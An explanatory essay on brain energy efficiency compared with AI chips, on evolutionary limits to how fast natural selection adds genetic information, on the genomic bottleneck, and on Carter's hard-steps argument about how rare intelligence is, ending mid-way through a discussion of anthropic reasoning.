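The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single advanced AI chip draws hundreds. For an animal, though, 20 watts is a lot. An infant's brain uses close to half of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres per second, and many are far slower. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 million metres per second, more than a million times as fast. The brain's materials limit its speed, because a nerve signal advances only as charged atoms cross the fibre's membrane, stretch by stretch. Thicker and better insulated fibres are faster, but they take up more room.

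Comparing neurons' firing rates with processor clock speeds is much less informative. ZME Science reports that neurons could fire up to 500 times a second but average about 4, because each signal uses energy. A processor's clock ticks billions of times a second. But one firing can affect thousands of other neurons, while a tick only synchronizes the chip's circuits, so neither number measures how much work is done.

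### Energy per word and per operation

People speak at about 200 words a minute, which at 20 watts comes to 6 joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared this with 12 language models running on NVIDIA chips and found that the models used less energy per word. Both sides of the comparison count words, but they don't include the same things. The brain's 6 joules also pay for sight, balance and keeping the body alive. The models' figure leaves out training, and it depends on batching, which means handling many requests at once:

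energy per word = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy each word needs on its own, and k is the energy needed to move the model's data through memory. All the requests in a batch share k, but a brain has to be efficient with a batch of one.

We can also compare brains and AI chips by operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, by an average firing rate of 0.7 per second and divides by the brain's 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. In a survey of 170 AI chips, most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that use low-precision numbers approached or exceeded that figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates a larger advantage for the brain, at roughly 30 to 3,000 times the sustained efficiency of machine-learning hardware.

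These ratios depend on what counts as an operation, since a synapse releases chemicals, somewhat unreliably, while a chip multiplies two numbers. Lloyd and Reilly get a few trillion operations a second for the whole brain if they count only neurons firing, and about 10¹⁹ if they count every signalling molecule released or bound. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that efficiency comparisons mean nothing unless they state each system's boundaries and which energy use they include.

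Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how much computing would be enough to match what the brain can do. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) plausible. The brain uses about 20 watts, so this is between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100 chip, from 2022, has a peak of about 1.4 × 10¹², which falls inside that range, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the brain or the chip is more efficient.

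### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat per bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The table shows how far above this limit various operations are. The protein figure comes from *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023). The others are calculated from energy figures for nerve cells in *Cytoskeletal Signaling* and for chips in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

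| Operation | Energy used, as a multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | about 10, to within a factor of ten |
| Sending a bit across a synapse | about 300,000 |
| Sending a bit by nerve impulses | 30 million to 300 million |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip, per bit | about 200,000 |
| Fetching those numbers from memory, per bit | about 7 billion |

Protein-making comes by far the closest to the best possible efficiency. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) finds that larger bacteria use less total energy per amino acid, approaching the amount used by the protein-building machinery alone.

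The rows for nerve impulses and memory both describe moving a bit from one place to another, and the brain does this with about 20 to 200 times less energy than the chip. But the chip delivers the bit in a fraction of a microsecond, while a nerve impulse takes milliseconds. Speed matters because a device can approach the Landauer limit only by working very slowly.

A separate calculation for a single neuron gives a similar result. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, estimate that resetting a neuron after it fires takes at least 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each firing carries 6 bits, the energy per bit is about 15 million times the limit, and they think the true figure is about 100 times higher.

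They argue that almost all of this energy moves signals around inside the cell. They use "computation" only for the last stage, where the signals add up and trigger the neuron. About 5,000 inputs together raise its voltage by 16 millivolts, or 3.2 microvolts each, and random thermal noise is about 3.8 microvolts. Inputs much smaller than this would be hard to distinguish from noise, so the neuron seems to use signals about as small as physics allows. They therefore predict, from a model, that this final step, which accounts for about 0.002% of the energy, uses close to the minimum possible.

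In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026), Ma and Guo make the far bolder claim that the brain reaches 79% of the Landauer limit. An earlier version of their study, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), contains the calculation. They multiply 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 128 bits per operation and by kT ln 2 to get 2.37 watts, then compare this with the roughly 3 watts that the brain spends on computing and communication.

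That number of operations is a maximum that Ma and Guo extrapolated from simulated clusters of idealised neurons, and nobody has observed it in a brain. With 10¹⁵ FLOPS, Carlsmith's middle estimate, the same formula gives 0.0004 watts and an efficiency of about 0.01%. Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference, but they also treat the 79% as support for their model, which is circular.

People also disagree about whether kT ln 2 is the right yardstick. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the practical limits. By his estimate, a reliable bit needs about 50 times kT ln 2, and wires lose further energy along their length. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers that a machine could in principle recover the energy that represents a bit, and that moving a bit takes no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through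 space, for example, carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which discard the energy that represents a bit, and that the brain is one of them. Both positions can be true, because the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum but may still be near the practical minimum for machines of its kind.

### Moving signals and processing them

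The brain spends most of its signalling energy on communication. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, divided the energy used by the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, between computation and communication. They defined computation as the currents neurons use to combine their inputs, and communication as nerve impulses and the release of signalling chemicals. In the final version, published in 2021, computation used 0.1 watts and communication used 3.5 watts.

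That makes communication about 97% of the total, whereas Levy's 2014 study put it at 99.998%. The two figures don't conflict, because the earlier study placed the boundary between computation and communication inside the neuron and counted most of the combining of inputs as communication. Comparing 0.1 watts with the full power of an AI chip would be wrong, because the chip's total includes the energy for moving data.

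In chips, too, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. We can't compare that directly with the brain's ratio of 35, because a chip may use a number many times after fetching it. But in both cases, improving the arithmetic alone would save little energy.

### Is the layout optimal?

If communication takes most of the energy, selection should favour short connections. In the 1990s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak tested this on a roundworm whose neurons form 11 main clusters. These clusters could be arranged along the body in about 40 million orders, and the real order needs the least wiring.

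Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) got a different result when they looked at individual neurons. On a computer, they rearranged the worm's neurons while keeping every connection, which reduced the total wiring by nearly half. Rearranging areas of the macaque monkey's cortex reduced it by about a third. They pointed out that long connections let a signal reach distant neurons in fewer steps. That is a good reason to have long connections, but it doesn't explain the positions of the neurons, because moving them leaves the number of steps the same.

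*Beyond scaling* explains that larger brains are harder to wire because long-range wiring grows faster than the tissue it connects, and that different animals have different solutions. Rodent brains stay small, while in primates a smaller share of neurons keeps long-range connections as the brain grows. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* suggests that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and energy use. Bird brains have a different layout, and Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The primate brain clearly doesn't maximize neurons per gram, but nobody knows how much that number matters for intelligence.

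Levy and colleagues write that organisms in general are not optimal, but that "bits and pieces" of them can be, where local conditions have stayed the same for a very long time. This fits measurements showing that rods and molecular motors come close to physical limits. Parts of a neuron may too, given that they must work with proteins, membranes and salty water. But nobody has shown that the human brain's neurons are arranged in the best possible way, even for those materials, and engineers can use other materials.

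## How fast can natural selection build something new?

Building an organ takes many gene variants, and each has to spread through a whole population. A variant spreads because organisms without it die young or have fewer offspring. A population can lose only so many of its young this way before it shrinks, which limits how many variants can spread at once. Since the 1950s, biologists have tried to use this limit to calculate how fast evolution can go.

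### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 J. B. S. Haldane counted what he called selective deaths, the extra deaths among organisms that lack a beneficial variant. (A birth that fails to happen counts the same as a death.) Take an asexual population of N organisms in which a share p carries the variant, and the rest are more likely to die by an amount s. In one generation there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths. Adding these up from the variant's starting frequency, p₀, until it has taken over gives:

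total selective deaths ≈ N × ln(1/p₀)

If one organism in 10,000 carries the variant at the start, the total number of deaths from selection is 9.2 times the size of the population. This total doesn't depend on the advantage s, because stronger selection kills more organisms per generation but takes fewer generations. In a typical sexual species the total is about twice as large, and Haldane used 30 times the population size as a cautious average. He also guessed that selection could account for about 10% of deaths over the long run. Each substitution, in which one variant replaces another throughout the population, would then take 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations.

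Haldane saw no problem with this, though later writers called it "Haldane's dilemma". In his summary, he wrote that the figure "accords with the observed slowness of evolution". *Haldane's non-dilemma* (2007), published on The Panda's Thumb, quotes that line to rebut a creationist author's claim that he reached the figure reluctantly.

*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) traces two weak points in the calculation through the later literature. One is that Haldane compared the average organism with an ideal one that carries every beneficial variant spreading at the time. When many variants are spreading at once, no such organism exists. In 1970 Warren Ewens instead compared the average with the fittest organism likely to be alive, which in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With that comparison, if each variant has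 a 1% advantage, a substitution can finish about every 20 generations without exceeding Haldane's 10%.

Ewens's correction doesn't explain where the selective deaths come from. In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately worked out how many young a population can lose to selection. If each adult produces k young that survive accidents, and the favoured variant starts at frequency p₀, the shortest possible gap between substitutions is ln(1/p₀) / ln k generations. Haldane's 10% corresponds to k = 1.1 and a gap of 97 generations. If k were 2, the gap would be 13 generations.

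A great deal therefore depends on the 10% figure, which nobody had tested. Matheson and colleagues estimated the share of deaths due to selection by growing 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of location, water and crowding. The share ranged from 8.5% to 95%. The conditions were artificial, and people have far fewer offspring than weeds, so these figures don't apply to our ancestors, but they show that 10% is not a general upper limit. Matheson and colleagues also found that no single formula works once selection acts at several stages of life. For example, the death of an adult tree removes its seeds but also lets in light for saplings.

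### Counting in bits

Motoo Kimura measured the same process in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of possibilities. A variant that goes from one organism in 10,000 to all of them adds log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. This is Haldane's logarithm in different units, and *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with noticing that the cost of selection equals the information gained. *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (Kimura, 1960) gives a rate of 0.29 bits per generation. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) puts the total since the Cambrian period began, 500 million years ago, at about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Kimura used Haldane's 300 generations as an input, so his figure is not an independent check on Haldane's.

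Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit, first published in 1995, on how fast selection can add information to a species' phenotype. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species gains one bit. With b young per pair, the limit is about log₂(b/2) bits per generation, because only two of the b can survive on average. The limit is one bit for four young and three bits for sixteen. It applies to the total across all of the species' traits.

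In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for sexual species. In his model a genome is a list of G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If G is 10,000 and the positions start at random, organisms have 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 40. Recombination then spreads the scores out again, so the next round of selection can raise the average by nearly as much. Without recombination, the survivors' descendants soon resemble one another, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay found that a population gains at most about one bit per generation without sex, and on the order of √G bits with it. For a genome with 10⁸ useful bits, √G is 10,000.

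Worden calls the assumption that good positions add up "absurd". A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. This is a reasonable objection for parts that are useless on their own, but multiplication alone doesn't restore the limit, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten stages, each with a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the organ takes 1,300 generations to evolve, at 0.03 bits per generation. He argues that sex can't make any stage spread faster. But sex allows hundreds of variants affecting other traits to spread during the same 1,300 generations and end up in the same animals.

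The most general result so far comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what mutation and drift alone would produce. They prove that:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures (in bits) how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and up to 2 for sexual ones. This limit is N times looser than those of Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their models, so that selection alone had to bring each variant to fixation. In a finite population, drift brings some variants to fixation, and weak selection only has to change the odds. A variant near the drift barrier gains little information, but thousands of them together can change a trait greatly. Strong selection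 is much less efficient, because its main effect is to make a variant spread sooner. Real populations may stay far below the limit.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 post by the AI theorist Yudkowsky, tried to calculate how much genetic information selection can protect from mutation. He assumed one bit of selection per generation in mammals, one copying error per 10⁸ DNA letters, and one death to remove each harmful mutation, and concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. The results of his own simulation contradicted this, and he added a notice to the post that the calculation had failed. The flaw, as later explained on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, is that one death can remove many mutations. For example, if organisms carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 100, removing the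 worse half of the population lowers the average by about 80.

### The human line since the chimpanzee

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly 6.5 million years ago, which is 260,000 generations at 25 years each. The table shows the result of applying each rule to that many generations.

| Rule | Most that selection could add in 260,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Haldane, one substitution per 300 generations | about 870 substitutions |
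| Ewens, one per 20 generations | about 13,000 substitutions |
| Kimura, 0.29 bits per generation | about 9 kilobytes |
| Worden, roughly one bit per generation | about 32 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, 600 bits per generation | about 20 megabytes |

The last row uses Hledík and colleagues' example, with an effective population size of 10,000 and C = 0.03. They think gains that large are unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and environmental changes would have reversed some of the progress.

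The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. If half of those changes happened in the human line, it accumulated 17.5 million, or 20,000 times as many as Haldane's rule allows. TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CB121* records a creationist argument that humans and apes have therefore not had enough time to diverge from a common ancestor.

Most of the differences spread by drift, which requires no selective deaths, whereas the argument assumes that selection had to spread them all. In a population of N people, each neutral mutation has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to everyone, but it can arise in any of 2N copies of the genome, so neutral substitutions accumulate at the same rate as neutral mutations arise in each copy. Each copy of the human genome gains about 36 mutations per generation, which gives 9.4 million in 260,000 generations. Much of the rest is probably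 older than the split, because members of the ancestral population already differed from one another. In 1968, Kimura used Haldane's limit to argue that most changes in DNA are neutral.

The number of changes that selection actually spread is uncertain. A typical human protein has changed by about one amino acid since the split, or about 20,000 changes in all. If selection spread a tenth of them, that would be 2,000, which is more than Haldane's rule allows but well within Ewens's. Changes in the DNA that controls when genes are active would add to the total.

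### How long does an eye take?

In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger asked how long selection would take to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into an eye like a fish's. In their sequence, the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms as protein becomes denser in the clear tissue in front. Each stage forms a sharper image than the one before.

They divided the route into changes of 1% in some length, width or density and counted 1,829 of them. Multiplied together, these amount to an 80-million-fold change. Then they used the one-trait form of Lande's equation, with values they chose to be pessimistic. Half of the variation is heritable, the trait typically varies by 1% around its average, and the animals that breed exceed the average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation:

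change per generation = 0.5 × 0.01 × 1% = 0.005%

At that rate, the whole sequence takes about 364,000 generations. A lineage of small sea animals that breed once a year would complete it in less than half a million years.

This is a calculation about a path that Nilsson and Pelger laid out themselves, though popular accounts have often called it a computer simulation. It assumes the light-sensitive cells, the pigment behind them and a steady supply of heritable variation, and it leaves out the nerve cells that use the image. Still, even very weak selection is fast by geological standards if the path is smooth. The calculation can't be used to estimate how long a lineage has to wait if the path contains a rare or difficult mutation.

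### How much design does a brain need?

A brain looks far harder to specify than an eye. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. Listing the target of every synapse would take 36 bits per synapse, or about 450 terabytes in total. The genome has 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is about 600,000 times too small to hold that list.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in 2019. A tiny roundworm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses doesn't face it, because its genome could list every connection thousands of times over. The human genome has to contain rules instead, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador argued that animals depend heavily on inherited wiring, since many can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth. He also argued that fitting the wiring into a genome favours simple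 rules that work in many situations.

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial neural networks in 2024. They gave each neuron in a large network a short label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. This compressed some networks by several orders of magnitude, and the networks rebuilt from the compressed rules performed nearly as well as fully trained ones before any learning of their own. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. A short set of rules can therefore specify a capable network, but the researchers found their rules by gradient descent, so the experiment doesn't show how long natural selection would need to find similar ones.

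Worden uses his speed limit to estimate how much of the human brain's design is specifically human. Animals with brains have gone through perhaps 100 million generations. If brains gained a tenth of a bit of design in each generation, they would have gained 10 million bits in total, or a little over a megabyte. The two million years in which the human brain grew fastest are only about 80,000 generations, which at the same rate would add one kilobyte. Worden concludes that our brains contain very little new design. Hledík and colleagues' bound is looser, so the arithmetic can't establish this, but there is anatomical evidence for it.

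### A larger primate brain

Three million years ago our ancestors had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Ours average about 1,350. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated the number of neurons in brains by dissolving them into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. They reported in 2009 that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected in a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain with that many would weigh more than 30 kilograms, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. The dense packing of neurons that makes our brains possible is therefore much older than humans.

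Some of the wiring changed too, which neuron counts can't show. For instance, the bundle of fibres that links the main language areas reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. Our brains also take far longer to mature.

Several of the genes involved arose by duplication. *ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of an older gene, and a later single-letter mutation changed the protein it makes. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, the fetuses developed a larger cortex with more of the cells that produce neurons. *NOTCH2NL* genes, also copies, keep such cells dividing for longer, and *SRGAP2C* makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number. Mice given the human version of one regulatory sequence outside the genes grew brains about 12% larger than mice given the chimpanzee version. These experiments don't show how much cleverer any of these changes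 made our ancestors. In living people, brain size depends on a very large number of variants with tiny effects. Hledík and colleagues find that selection is most efficient on traits of this kind.

The human brain grew slowly compared with what selection can do. At Nilsson and Pelger's pessimistic rate of 0.005% per generation, a brain would triple in size in about 22,000 generations, or 550,000 years. The actual growth took more than five times as long. Food, childbirth and long childhoods probably limited it more than how fast selection can work.

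### Small changes and large gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that improvements to a mind do not run into steeply diminishing returns, at least between the chimpanzee level and ours. He reasoned that selection works by small modifications and had only a few million years to turn our common ancestor with chimpanzees into us, so the changes can't have been very complicated. Brains grew about threefold, yet humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, which looks like much more than a threefold gain. He also pointed out that selection kept favouring larger brains for a long time despite the energy they use. If extra intelligence had quickly become less useful, that growth should have stopped early.

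The main reply is that reaching the Moon took accumulated knowledge as well as brains. People learn from one another and add to what they learn, so knowledge accumulates over thousands of years with little genetic change. *Homo sapiens* has had brains of roughly modern size for about 300,000 years but has farmed for only about 12,000 and written for about 5,000. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected cases of explorers who starved or fell ill where local people lived well. In 1861, for example, Burke and Wills were stranded in the Australian interior and wasted away eating a fern that the Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely.

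A 2007 experiment by Herrmann and colleagues supports this reply. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but far better on tests that involved learning from others or reading their intentions. The children were still developing, so the result doesn't show that adult humans reason about objects no better than apes. It does suggest that the ability to learn from other people develops early and distinguishes humans from other apes.

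Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also objected in 2018 that selection had never favoured chimpanzees for inventing technology, so they are a poor measure of what a brain of their size could achieve under such selection. A small change that redirected existing abilities towards learning and invention could then produce a large jump, but further changes of the same size would not necessarily produce more large jumps.

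The cultural reply weakens Yudkowsky's inference, but genes still played a part. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned to use tools and dozens of signs, but none has learned to hold an ordinary conversation. Some fairly small set of genetic changes made cumulative culture possible. But the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer also includes thousands of years of other people's discoveries, so we can't infer from it how much a threefold increase in brain size achieves by itself.

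## Do 3.8 billion years show that intelligence was hard to find?

Reasoning appeared very late in the history of life, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks took this as a sign that it is the easy part of intelligence. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he dated the first single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, insects to 450 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to the last 5,000 years. Creatures that could sense their surroundings, move about and stay alive took nearly all of that time to evolve, so he thought those abilities must be much harder to produce. He wrote that language, expert knowledge and reason are "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

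Moravec had drawn a similar lesson in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play draughts well, but none could see and move as well as a one-year-old child. He pointed out that selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, an old ability is hard for a machine to match because selection has had so long to refine it, not necessarily because it was hard for evolution to find.

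### Why the delay was so long

Most of the delay that Brooks relied on had nothing to do with perception and movement in animals. The first known nervous systems appeared about 87% of the way from the common ancestor of all cells to the present. Once animals had light-sensitive cells, Nilsson and Pelger's calculation suggests that a good eye could have evolved in under half a million years.

Part of the delay came from a lack of oxygen. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, report that oxygen in the air settled near today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago, about 91% of the way through Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. Humans could not have lived on the early Earth, however easy their brains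 were to evolve.

Elapsed time also overstates how hard intelligence was to find if selection was not favouring it. Shulman and Bostrom note that where animals usually die young, the ability to learn has little time to benefit them. Contests between immune systems and parasites also drove much of selection.

The speed at which reasoning evolved is also hard to interpret, because reasoning built on a primate brain that could already do a great deal. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but that a creature without concepts can get only so far. If so, human thought needed more than better sensing and reacting. Whatever else it needed could have evolved quickly because it was easy to evolve, or because our ancestors were lucky.

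### Carter's argument

We can't infer from our existence alone whether intelligence evolves on nine planets in ten or on one in a million, because observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. This bias is called an observation selection effect. We may learn more from when we appeared.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared two lengths of time. Intelligent life had taken about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, and he expected the Sun to support life for about 10 billion. These are surprisingly close, since the burning of a star has no obvious connection with the speed of evolution. Carter considered three possible values for the average time that intelligence would take to evolve if planets lasted for ever:

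- If it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared when the Earth was young.
- If it were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, that would be an unexplained coincidence.
- If it were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would usually take a large part of their habitable time.

He chose the last and concluded that intelligent life is rare. To explain why it takes so long to evolve, he proposed that our evolution included one or two hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. His candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

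According to later climate models, the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about 1 billion years, though some models allow nearly 2 billion. That puts our arrival much closer to the end of the habitable period than Carter thought, which suggests more hard steps under his model.

### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a step takes a years on average and has the same chance of happening in every year. If t is much shorter than a, the chance that the step happens within t years is about t/a. For two steps with average waits a₁ and a₂, the chance that both happen would be about (t/a₁) × (t/a₂) if they could come in either order. Only half of those cases have the right order, so we divide by two. With n steps there are n! possible orders (n! means 1 × 2 × … × n), which gives:

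chance of finishing by time t ≈ tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

For example, two steps that each take 100 billion years on average have about a 1 in 800 chance of both happening within 5 billion years. Within 10 billion years the chance is about four times as high. With seven steps, doubling the time would multiply the chance by 128.

Among planets that finish all n steps before their habitable time T runs out, the share that finish by some earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The average waits cancel, so we can use this formula without knowing how hard the steps were.

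Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation of this kind by the economist Robin Hanson. If the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, then T is about 5.6 billion years and we arrived after about 4.5 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 22%. The table gives the result for other numbers of steps.

| Hard steps | Average time left after the last one | Chance that at least 1.1 billion years are left |
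|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 52% |
| 7 | 700 million years | 22% |
| 12 | 430 million years | 7% |
| 20 | 270 million years | 1% |
| 100 | 55 million years | one in 3 billion |

A long chain of hard steps would therefore have left us much less time. The model rules out hundreds of them, but we can't use it to tell how hard each one was. Hanson explained why with an example. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one person in 10,000 will succeed. Among those who do, the two easiest locks take about their usual time, but the other three take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. If the hardest lock normally took a million years, those who succeeded would still open it in about 0.24 hours on average.

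Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that researchers introduced this mathematical model in 1953 to explain cancer. A cell usually needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each takes far longer than a lifetime to occur in any given cell. But a person has some 30 trillion cells, so people still often get cancer, and the risk rises with age roughly as a power law. Unlike doctors, who can observe millions of patients, we have only one planet to observe.

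Estimates of the number of hard steps vary. If a planet's habitable period T contains n hard steps, the wait for each step and the time left after the last one should each average T/(n + 1). With the habitable period of 5.4 billion years that Hanson and colleagues use, the 1.1 billion years still to come imply about four hard steps, while the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply about twelve. Other researchers have proposed four steps or five to six, and one found that up to twelve would fit.

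The most popular candidates in the surveys by Mills and colleagues are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This regular spacing is weak evidence for Carter's model, though supporters often cite it. Under the model, the gaps are equal only on average, and in any single history they should vary by nearly as much as their average length.

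A more serious difficulty is that we orbit the Sun rather than a small red star. Small red stars make up about three quarters of all stars and burn for far longer than the Sun, and a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as the Earth would be ten million times as likely to complete seven hard steps. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, agree with Carter and predict that planets around these stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues suggest instead that expanding alien civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so species like ours can arise only early on. Either explanation could be right, but each adds an assumption to the model.

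### How rare, and according to whom?

Carter asked how many hard steps there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language) and asked how long each would take on average. They started from a prior (an assumption about what is likely before seeing the data) that gave equal weight to every factor of ten in the waiting time. They then updated it using the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a history in which all four happened in time. They found that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

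This result depends heavily on the prior. The dates make very short waits unlikely, but they fit a wait of 10²⁰ years about as well as one of 10¹¹. Suppose the dates rule out average waits below 100 million years, and we treat each factor of ten above that as equally likely, up to some maximum we choose. If the maximum is 10²⁰ years, the range covers twelve factors of ten, and ten of them lie above 10 billion years, so a hard step is 83% likely. If the maximum is 10¹¹ years, the figure is 33%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that an exceptionally conservative prior would overturn their conclusion. So would evidence that a transition happened more than once, or a good explanation of the delays that doesn't rely on rare chance events.

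In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping tried to reduce the influence of the prior and reached a milder result. He put the odds that intelligence is rare at only 3 to 2, and the odds that life starts quickly on a planet like ours at nearly 3 to 1. Even the early start of life is hard to interpret. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) points out that if later steps are slow, observers will exist only on planets where life happened to begin early.

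Mills and colleagues offer an explanation of the delays that doesn't rely on rare chance events. Carter wrote that he could hardly think of a reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed, and they reply that geologists can easily think of several. In their model, each transition could happen only once the environment allowed it, and there may have been no hard steps. If the Earth became fit for humans 400 million years ago and stays so for another 1.1 billion, we arrived about a quarter of the way through the available time, and the coincidence Carter set out to explain mostly disappears.

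They also have to explain why the five candidate steps seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same steps and died out. For example, the ancestor of plants and most algae acquired its photosynthetic structures by taking in a bacterium, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists long thought the first case was the only one. Only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species are known, and if a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about it.

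Alternatively, the first lineage to take an evolutionary step may have prevented others from repeating it. The first microbes to release oxygen may have outcompeted any that evolved the ability later. The oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. Oxygen can't account for the timing of the first two candidate hard steps, which came before there was oxygen in the air. The rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely, which would only move the difficulty from biology to geology. And a brain like ours could still have been improbable even after the environment allowed it. They propose looking for oxygen on many Earth-like planets around other stars as a test. If they are right, it should be common on the older ones, but astronomers can't yet examine enough such planets.

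*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses their model but still singles out the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks, which is close to Carter's original pair. For now, the environment explains the delays at least as easily as luck does, especially the delays before animals and humans appeared.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

In Carter's argument, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading views.

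The self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption is the further claim that our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

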